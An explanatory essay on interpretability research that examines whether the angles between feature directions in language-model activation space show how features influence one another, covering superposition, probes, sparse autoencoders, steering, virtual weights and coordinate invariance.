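# Whether the geometry of features in activation space reveals how they influence one another

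## What are features and the angles between them?

Feature geometry is the arrangement of the directions that represent concepts inside a neural network. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, have found that many human concepts correspond to particular directions in the space of those lists. One direction may distinguish happy from sad, another formal from colloquial language. Any two directions form an angle, and thousands of them form clusters, right angles and tree-like arrangements. Researchers often take these patterns as evidence of which concepts the network processes separately, which affect each other, and which belong to broader ones. That inference conflates three separate questions: what the geometry is, where it came from, and whether the network computes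 with it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are the layer's activations. If there are d of them, the layer has a d-dimensional activation space, and each input gives one point in it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In UniAR, d is 4,096, so when the model processes the sentence "a person is happy", each layer represents the last word as a point with 4,096 coordinates.

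Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, keep one running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something from the result, then writes by multiplying its output by another matrix and adding it to the stream. The stream does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added since. The path that carries the initial vector straight to the model's output helps to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Because reading and writing are both linear, multiplying one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix gives the direct connection between them, even if many layers separate them. The paper calls these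 connections virtual weights.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that can be more or less active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a representation as linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of feature 1 on this input and w₁ is its write direction, the vector that enters the sum when the feature is active. The standard example uses word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, since only the last step, from strengths to vector, is linear. The term "feature"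 has no settled definition. The paper offers three working definitions without committing to one, though whether a representation is linear depends on the choice.

A later component detects a feature by taking an inner product of the activation vector with a read direction, which often differs from the feature's write direction. Suppose feature A has the write direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8). A component that reads A along (1, 0) gets 1 when only A is active at strength 1, and 0.6 when only B is. A component that reads A along (1, −0.75) still gets 1 from A but gets 0 from B. B's effect on the reading of A can therefore change even when both write directions stay the same.

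Some methods use this freedom. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns a pair of directions for each concept in vision networks, and considers forcing each read direction to be perpendicular to the write directions of the other concepts. The paper calls the read directions "decoding" directions, which can confuse newcomers.

### Cosines, and what chance alone produces

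Researchers usually report the angle between two directions as a cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it doesn't depend on their lengths. A and B above have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

In thousands of dimensions, unlike in two or three, two random vectors are usually close to perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If both vectors have length 1 and the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along axis 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each square averages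 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 384 the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. For UniAR's 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, and Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above chance only if it exceeds twice that value.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that training has kept two concepts apart, because two unrelated directions would also have a cosine near zero. But in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from the value expected by chance, even though the angle is still 84 degrees. Large collections need more caution, because 32,768 random directions in that space form about 537 million pairs, and some 300 of those would fall beyond five standard deviations by chance.

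The baseline also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but raw activations aren't. In UniAR's middle layers, two random text activations have an average cosine of 0.75 because they share a large common offset. Rescaling them to unit length and subtracting an overall mean lowers this to 0.17. Vectors built as differences between two sets of activations don't have this problem, because the offset cancels. When Zeng and colleagues built one happy–sad vector from sentences and another from images, the two had a cosine of 0.47, which is thirty standard deviations above chance, though the same cosine between two raw activations would have meant very little.

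### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis holds that trained networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. Earlier work had raised the idea, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues first stated it in full and demonstrated it in 2022.

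"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that compresses n features into m dimensions with a matrix W and is trained to reconstruct them with the transpose of W. Its output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset. Each feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When there are two dimensions and five features that are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important features at a right angle and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them, first in pairs that point in opposite directions and eventually all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

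In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes this addition, but it also weakens the neighbour's reading when the neighbour is present. The arrangement works well when features are rare, because two neighbours then seldom occur together.

The paper left open how far this carries over to large models, and results from late 2026 suggest that single neurons mix fewer unrelated concepts than the hypothesis led people to expect. The work still greatly influenced research methods. If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover that set. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this idea led from the toy network to sparse autoencoders.

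### How researchers obtain a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", recorded the activations at the last word, and averaged the differences to get one vector per layer. The method scales easily. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies it to 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories that express a concept and its opposite.

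A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. It learns weights w and an offset b so that, for an activation vector h, w·h + b is high when a given concept is present. The concept can be fairly abstract. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied single activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer at once, noted which copies led to the right answer, and trained probes to predict this from the vector alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached an average score of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

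Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features from unlabeled activations. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) gives the usual equations. An encoder turns the activation h into z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), which is much longer than h, and training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is the write direction of one learned feature, and the matching row of Wₑ is its read direction. People or other language models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. In a dictionary of features for Gemma-2-9B, for example, feature 5340 is labeled as related to JSON, a data format. Labels can mislead, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) indicates.

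All three methods yield a vector that researchers can use to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. When Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR towards formal language on messages to a friend, the number of contractions over twenty prompts fell from 49 to 0. Ablation either replaces h with h − (h·v)v for a unit vector v, which removes the component along v, or switches off chosen SAE features. The second approach may require switching off many features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on refusal in a small Gemma model where researchers had to ablate 2,538 SAE features, with "backup" features becoming active as others were switched off.

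### One concept, several directions

The three recipes do not agree for the probes on reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the difference of means and the probe's weights pointed in quite different directions. They compared the weights with the probe's activation pattern, which describes how activations vary with the probe's output and is computed by multiplying the covariance matrix of the activations by the weights. The pattern nearly coincided with the difference of means (median cosine 0.99), but its median cosine with the weights was only 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

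A probe's weights can differ from the difference of class means because a classifier also has to cancel noise. For example, if coordinate 1 carries the concept plus some noise and coordinate 2 carries only the same noise, the class means differ only along (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise. Its cosine with the difference of means is 0.71. The probe's weights are a good read direction, while the difference of means is closer to a write direction. In practice, though, the difference of means is also used for reading, as in the mass-mean probe described in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

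The gap is sometimes small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two vectors for compassion and found average cosines of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lowest value where the two classes overlapped most. This fits the explanation above, because cancelling noise helps a probe less when the classes are well separated.

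SAE directions also differ from differences of means. Xie measured the cosine between an SAE write direction and the difference of means for the same instruction: 0.49 for writing in capitals, 0.45 for JSON, and 0.10 for a limit on length. All three are far above chance but far below 1, the value for identical directions. Steering with the difference of means produced valid JSON in 98% of cases, compared with 44% for SAE feature 5340. Researchers disagree about how SAEs compare in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that SAEs did worse than differences of means at both detecting and steering concepts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributed part of this gap to poor feature selection, and nearly tripled the steering scores by choosing features better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

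The choice of dictionary affects both which features are found and the angles between them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), 657 features of a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) picked out the features that best detect words starting with "a", "ac", "ak" and so on. The median cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072, so they would look related in the smaller dictionary but orthogonal in the larger one. The larger dictionary also allowed more features to be active at once.

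Perhaps the most awkward case for reasoning from angles comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which built vectors for one behaviour in four ways. On all three models, the vectors found by optimisation were nearly orthogonal to the difference-of-means vectors (cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value), about what chance would produce, yet they had comparable effects on behaviour.

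### What people infer from the angles

Three readings of feature geometry recur in the literature. They make different claims and need different evidence.

The first is that orthogonal directions mean independent features. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents two games in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie on a separate axis. The right angle between the plane and the axis reflects that the coin toss has no bearing on the hand game. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the argument behind this picture precise. If changing concept B must leave the reading of concept A unchanged, then A's read direction has to be orthogonal to the shift that B causes. This condition relates A's read direction to B's write direction. In that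 paper's setting, each concept's read and write directions coincide, so the concept directions are orthogonal. When the read and write directions differ, as in the example of (1, −0.75), that conclusion does not follow.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered with SAE features for several concepts. The effects of different features added up almost perfectly, with no sign of interaction, yet steering one concept still shifted others. The paper concludes that separate subspaces are not enough to establish independence, and that one has to compare the model's outputs before and after an intervention.

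On the second reading, features with close directions interact. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) computes cosines between SAE write directions "to evaluate the way of interactions among the features". Around one key feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, it found close matches in adjacent layers, and both the similarity and the effect of steering tended to decrease with distance from that layer. This suggests interaction, but near-identical vectors in neighbouring layers may be one feature that the residual stream carries along, rather than two features that interact. Directions can also overlap because the model packs unrelated features into the same dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which could share dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text.

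The third reading is that nested arrangements, with "dog" inside "mammal" inside "animal", form a hierarchy that the network uses. Ivanov and colleagues point to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose activations place species on a curved surface according to their evolutionary relationships. From this and similar findings, they conclude that geometry is "a core mechanism by which features coexist and interact". This reading assumes more beyond the angles themselves than the other two do. Related species have similar DNA, and similar inputs tend to produce nearby activations, so a family tree could appear in a model's activation space even if no later layer used it.

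## What does it mean for one feature to depend on another?

A later layer uses the family tree in Evo 2's activations only if changing the tree would change what that layer does. Saying that a layer uses the tree, or that one feature influences another, is therefore a claim about cause and effect. Feature C has a *computational dependency* on an earlier feature A if changing A and letting the rest of the network run as usual changes C. C can also be an output, such as the score of a candidate next word.

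### Why the definition needs an intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are observations, interventions, and claims about what would have happened on one particular input. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still do nothing to produce the refusal, because an earlier layer could have caused both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there has an effect on the prompts tested, though the model may have other ways to refuse.

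Computing the cosine between two features involves no intervention. But unlike epidemiologists, interpretability researchers have every weight of the system they study, so they can sometimes calculate the result of an intervention before running it. Feature geometry is useful to the extent that it enters this calculation.

Let h be the activations in A's layer on some input, w_A the write direction of A, and a_C(h) the strength that C then reaches. Adding δ units of A gives:

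effect of A on C = a_C(h + δw_A) − a_C(h)

A positive δ steers towards A, and a δ equal to minus A's current strength ablates it. If A is inactive on this input, ablating it changes nothing, but steering towards it may still change C.

### Direct and total effects

The formula gives a total effect, which counts every route from A to C. A direct effect leaves out the routes that pass through other features. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Likewise, a feature's effects can cancel out. If A adds 0.5 to C directly but also activates a feature B that subtracts 0.5 from C, ablating A leaves C unchanged even though both routes are strong.

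Isolating a direct effect means holding the intermediate variables fixed. In a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, the size of the effect can depend on the values at which they are held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect on this patient if aspirin is held at a nonzero dose, but none if aspirin is withheld.

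In language models, too, the measured effect of one component can depend on the state of the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small model into subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one subcomponent in layer 2 lowered this to 0.243, a drop of 0.304. Ablating a different subcomponent, in layer 3, lowered it to 0.158, and ablating the layer-2 one as well lowered it to 0.046, a further drop of only 0.112. Both drops correctly measure the layer-2 subcomponent's effect, but for different settings of the rest of the network.

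### Averages, single inputs and signs

A network can process the same prompt with and without an intervention, so researchers can measure the intervention's effect on a single input. This effect can differ greatly from the average across inputs. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so most studies report averages over groups.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten SAE features in GPT-2, each of which responds to one name, on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. It measures the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Ablating a feature narrowed the gap by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. If that name were the answer in one prompt out of ten, the average over all prompts would be about 0.07, which doesn't match the effect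 in either group. Ablating all ten features together lowered the average gap only from 3.71 to 3.32, and the model still picked the right name on 98.4% of prompts. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, so a small effect from ablation can mean that other parts of the network do the same job.

The size and sign of an effect should also be treated separately. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 SAE features in each of four models and compared the shift in output scores on each input with the feature's average shift. One measure is the average cosine between the two shifts, and another is the average absolute cosine. Suppose a feature shifts the scores by the same amount along the same line on every input, but in one direction on three quarters of inputs and in the opposite direction on the rest. The absolute measure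 is 1, its maximum, while the signed measure is only 0.5. The absolute measure alone therefore doesn't show whether the feature promotes or suppresses an output.

### Four relations between two features

People use words like "related" and "interfering" for at least four relations between features:

| Relation | What it compares | What one needs to find it | Same in both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
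| Co-activation | How often A and C are active on the same input | Activations on many inputs | Yes |
| Overlap | The write directions of A and C | The two vectors | Yes |
| Crosstalk | The reading of C with and without A's accidental contribution | A's strength, A's write direction, C's read direction | No |
| Computational dependency | C before and after a change in A | An intervention, or a calculation from the weights | No |

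Two features can activate together without either depending on the other. For example, both may respond to the same French texts because each is computed directly from the words, in which case changing one does not affect the other. Features can also overlap in activation space without activating together, as they would if a model stored marine biology and abstract algebra in the same dimensions.

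Crosstalk is closer to dependency, but a nonlinearity can prevent crosstalk from creating a dependency. In the toy network's pentagon, a feature adds 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. If the neighbour is absent, the offset and the ReLU keep its output at 0 with or without this crosstalk, so its output does not depend on the feature for that input. If the neighbour is present at strength 1, its output is 0.69 without the crosstalk and 1 with it. Dependency also includes connections that are not accidental, such as a "mammal" feature that a layer computes from "dog" and "cat".

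### The virtual weight

The simplest dependency to calculate is between a feature in the residual stream and a component that reads the stream directly. Let h = a_A w_A + a_B w_B + …, where a_A is the strength of A. Component C takes the inner product of h with its read direction r_C and adds an offset b. Multiplying this out gives:

r_C·h + b = a_A(r_C·w_A) + a_B(r_C·w_B) + … + b

If a_A rises by δ and the rest of the stream stays the same, the sum changes by δ(r_C·w_A). The factor r_C·w_A is the virtual weight from A to C. Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights between whole layers, and r_C·w_A is the same product for a single pair of features. It does not depend on C's own write direction.

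If what A wrote passes through a linear map M before reaching C, the virtual weight becomes r_C·(Mw_A). This matters for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, because once we know which tokens a head attends to, the rest of its computation is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

SAEs describe activations at one point in the network but don't show how a layer computes its output from its input. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can substitute for the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) factors one transcoder feature's contribution to a later one into the earlier feature's strength a_A, which varies with the input, and the virtual weight, which is the same for every input.

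Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this in *Circuit Tracing* to features that write to several layers, so the virtual weight uses the sum of everything A writes before C reads. They distinguish paths that stay in one token's residual stream, paths on which attention heads carry A's output to another token, and indirect paths through other features. On a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that normalise the stream. This makes all direct paths linear, so the contributions to C's input add up exactly.

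When attention patterns are frozen, a missing connection in the graph doesn't rule out a dependency, because A may influence C by changing where the model attends. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" showed almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain.

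### Paths with nonlinear steps

Without freezing, C's strength is some nonlinear function f of the activations in A's layer. For a small change δ, calculus gives an approximation:

f(h + δw_A) − f(h) ≈ δ ∇f(h)·w_A

The gradient ∇f(h) gives the rate at which C changes with each coordinate of h. It replaces the read direction r_C, and the two are equal on a purely linear path. On a nonlinear path, the gradient varies with the input, so A can raise C on one input and lower it on another even though every write direction stays the same. Duan uses this approximation to motivate a search for predictors of side effects, and relies on experiments to determine which predictors work.

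The approximation can fail badly for large changes. For example, if C is given by f(h) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), it is positive only when the two coordinates sum to more than 1. At h = (0.2, 0.3) the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts that A has no effect on C. But adding one unit of A in the direction (1, 0) raises the sum to 1.5 and C from 0 to 0.5.

An ordinary derivative also mixes direct and indirect effects. To isolate the direct effect, Bushnaq and colleagues stop the derivative from flowing through any subcomponent other than the source. They then multiply the result by the source's activation and by an estimate of how much the source matters on that input. By this measure, the strongest contribution to "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown" came from a subcomponent in layer 3. Ablating that subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his", which agreed with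 the calculation.

Attribution methods estimate a feature's influence without intervening on the model, and their estimates don't always match the effects of interventions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used several of these methods to score how much SAE features in GPT-2 Small contributed to sentiment classification. The scores agreed fairly well across methods (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the effects of ablation and steering. This may be partly because the scores were for probes trained on the features, while the interventions acted on the language model itself.

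### Two features in two dimensions

Two features can have orthogonal write directions even when one depends entirely on the other. Suppose A writes (1, 0), and C reads along (1, 0), passes the result through a ReLU, and writes (0, 1). The cosine between their write directions is 0, but the virtual weight from A to C is 1. Raising A from 0 to 1 therefore raises C from 0 to 1, and C has no other source. One would expect this arrangement in a layer that detects something and writes the result to an unused dimension.

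Now let C read along (0, 1) and write along (0.9, 0.436), which also has length 1. The cosine between the write directions is 0.9, so they are about 26 degrees apart. The virtual weight is 0, so A has no effect on C, however strongly A is active.

The cosine of 0.9 between the write directions of A and C limits how differently later components can read them. For example, a component D that reads along (1, 0) gets 1 from A and 0.9 from C. In general, if two write directions of length 1 have cosine c, any read direction of length 1 gets readings from them that differ by at most √(2 − 2c), which is 0.45 here and 0.14 for a cosine of 0.99. Features with close write directions therefore have similar linear effects on any component that reads both, but this similarity doesn't determine whether either feature affects the other.

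Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that the first arrangement is common in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They paired a feature already in the residual stream with one from the output of the next layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and looked for a third, target feature in the resulting stream that the pair predicted. This gave 262,735 candidate triples. In 38,125 of them, ablating the MLP feature changed the target feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these strong cases, both source features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target.

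A high cosine was still decent evidence of an effect, though a low one was poor evidence against it. Where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the triples showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. The result was weaker in the larger Gemma-3-4B, where 54% of the strong cases had both cosines below 0.7. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates in that model.

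### The symmetry argument

There is also a general reason why cosine alone cannot settle influence, and it holds however one obtained the directions:

1. The cosine gives a pair of features one number, whichever feature comes first.
2. Influence within a pair has two directions, A on B and B on A, and these can differ in size or sign.
3. A rule that uses only the cosine must make the same prediction for both directions.
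4. Wherever the two influences differ, the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

Steps 1 and 3 hold by definition, and step 4 follows from the others, so the argument depends on step 2. In the earlier example, the component that reads A along (1, −0.75) gets 0 from B. But a component that reads B along B's own write direction, (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.6 from A, even though the cosine is 0.6 either way. Between layers, influence at the same token can go only from earlier features to later ones. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They also found pairs of behaviours where steering the first strengthened the second, but steering the second weakened the first.

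The argument applies to any symmetric measure, including the distance between two vectors, but not to r_C·w_A, where the order matters. Knowing which layer of a transformer comes first answers the symmetry argument. But the cosine was still misleading in the two-dimensional example, where A came first both times. The argument doesn't rule out cosine predicting influence well on average, if most influences are roughly mutual.

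### When the cosine would be enough

Inferring A's influence on C from the cosine between their write directions requires a link between C's read and write directions. If r_C = k w_C for some positive number k, the virtual weight r_C·w_A equals k times the lengths of the two write directions times their cosine. The toy network behind the pentagon has this property because it reads with the transpose of the matrix it writes with, but a transformer's architecture does not enforce it.

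The path from A to C must also be linear, or close to linear over the range of the intervention. Otherwise, the relevant read direction is a gradient that changes with the input. Even a linear map M along the path can turn A's write direction w_A towards or away from C's read direction r_C, so the relevant cosine is between r_C and Mw_A.

Finally, one has to know when the features are active together. A virtual weight gives the effect that A would have on C if A were active, but Ameisen and colleagues found that features that never activate together can still have large virtual weights. They attributed these large weights to interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

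As one remedy, Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each virtual weight by the average strength of A, counting A as zero wherever C is inactive. A refined version emphasizes inputs on which C is strongly active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games, and the refined version filtered out many of these. But it also ranked some extremely small weights near the top because the features they connected were so often active together, which makes the ranking depend more on the data than on the geometry.

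### Orthogonality and statistical independence

Researchers sometimes use statistics to justify calling orthogonal features "independent". In statistics, two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that orthogonality neither implies statistical independence nor follows from it. Their lemma compares a linear classifier's score, w·H, with the amount of a concept, c·H, where w is the classifier's weights, c is the concept's direction, and H is the activations, in at least three dimensions.

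Readings along orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Let H be a random point on the unit sphere, and let w and c be two of the coordinate axes. The squares of H's coordinates sum to 1, so if its coordinate along w is 0.9, its coordinate along c must lie between −0.436 and 0.436.

For the failure in the other direction, take c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Let H be one of four points with equal probability, each of length 1:

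| H | c·H | w·H |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.775) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, −0.7, 0.387) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.7, 0.387) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.2, 0.775) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

All four combinations of readings are equally likely, so knowing the amount of the concept doesn't help predict the score, even though the directions are far from orthogonal. This example is a small case of the construction in Teneggi and Sulam's proof.

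They conclude that a concept can be important to a classifier whose weights are orthogonal to it, but they define importance by statistical dependence. Defining it by the effect of an intervention reverses the conclusion in both examples. On the sphere, adding any amount of c to H leaves the score unchanged, because w·c = 0. With the four points, adding one unit of c always raises the score by 0.6. The product w·c is a virtual weight, with w as the read direction and c as the write direction, and it gives the exact effect of adding one unit of c, whatever the distribution of H.

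## Do angles survive a change of coordinates?

A virtual weight r·w is the product of a read direction r, which turns activations into a number, and a write direction w, which is a displacement of the activations. Measuring the angle between two write directions requires an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying one displacement by another. The usual (Euclidean) inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it depends on the choice of coordinates.

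### A change that leaves every reading intact

Apply an invertible matrix M to every write direction and its inverse transpose, M⁻ᵀ, to every read direction. Every product of a read and a write direction stays the same:

(M⁻ᵀr)·(Mw) = rᵀM⁻¹Mw = r·w

Suppose features A and B write along the two axes, and two components read them along the same axes. Let M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first.

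| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's write direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B's write direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A's read direction | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B's read direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between the write directions | 90° | 45° |

Each component still gets 1 from its own feature and 0 from the other. Changing the top right entry of M can produce any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, and there is still no crosstalk.

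The cosine between A's read and write directions also changes, from 1 to 0.71, though their product is still 1. This affects comparisons between probes and steering vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no rule for converting read directions into write directions works in all coordinate systems unless one first chooses an inner product. They also sort common measurements by which coordinate changes preserve them. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, but M does not. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans and whether one subspace contains another.

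Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of a hidden layer in two small trained image classifiers by multiplying the layer by an invertible matrix and the final weights by the matrix's inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between the activations for two images changed by 0.133 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.050 in one for small photographs. In both networks, roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed.

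### Same function, different geometry

Cain altered networks after training, whereas Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, determine exactly which geometries a network with two linear layers could learn in the first place. Such a network outputs W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve it perfectly while the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

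They then worked out which further requirements would tie the geometry to the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, because the expected error then grows with the size of W₂ and the size of the hidden activations separately. The solutions that minimise this error all have the same hidden geometry, up to rotations and reflections, and in the example it reflects the hierarchy. Requiring the smallest total squared weights also fixes the geometry, but the result mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't fix the geometry, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

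The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks, though nobody has fully described it there. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits, then arranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label for any training image. In a stricter test, they changed the similarities between hidden activations while keeping the outputs identical, for example by duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights.

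### How far the argument reaches in a transformer

The matrix M from the first example would not work in a transformer's residual stream. Before a layer reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which rescales every vector to the same length by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. M stretches different vectors by different amounts. When only B is active, the vector's length grows from 1 to 1.41, so after the division B's reading is too small by that factor. Scaling up B's read direction would fix this case, but when A and B are both active at strength 1, the length grows by a factor of 1.58, so no fixed correction to the weights works for every input.

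Rotations don't have this problem because they preserve length. *ARO* (2026) explains that one can rotate everything that layers write to the stream and adjust everything that reads from it to match. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the only freedom in the residual stream is one rotation or reflection and one overall scale, shared by all layers. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if one keeps these gains separate instead of merging them into the neighbouring weights, one can generally only reorder the axes and flip their signs. In either case, all Euclidean angles between write directions stay the same.

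There are two exceptions. LayerNorm, an older method that GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as this subtraction followed by RMSNorm. Adding the same number to every coordinate of a write direction therefore changes its angles to other directions without changing the model's outputs. Subtracting the mean from each write direction before computing cosines removes this effect.

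The second exception is inside attention heads. A head computes attention scores by taking inner products between "query" and "key" vectors, so applying any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the model's function unchanged. Common ways of encoding word position restrict which matrices can be used, but some of those that remain are not rotations and can change the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that had identical outputs before it was applied.

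Training also favours some coordinates over others. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, is the same for all rotated versions of a network but increases under M. In the example above, the squared lengths of the four directions add up to 4 before the change and 6 after it.

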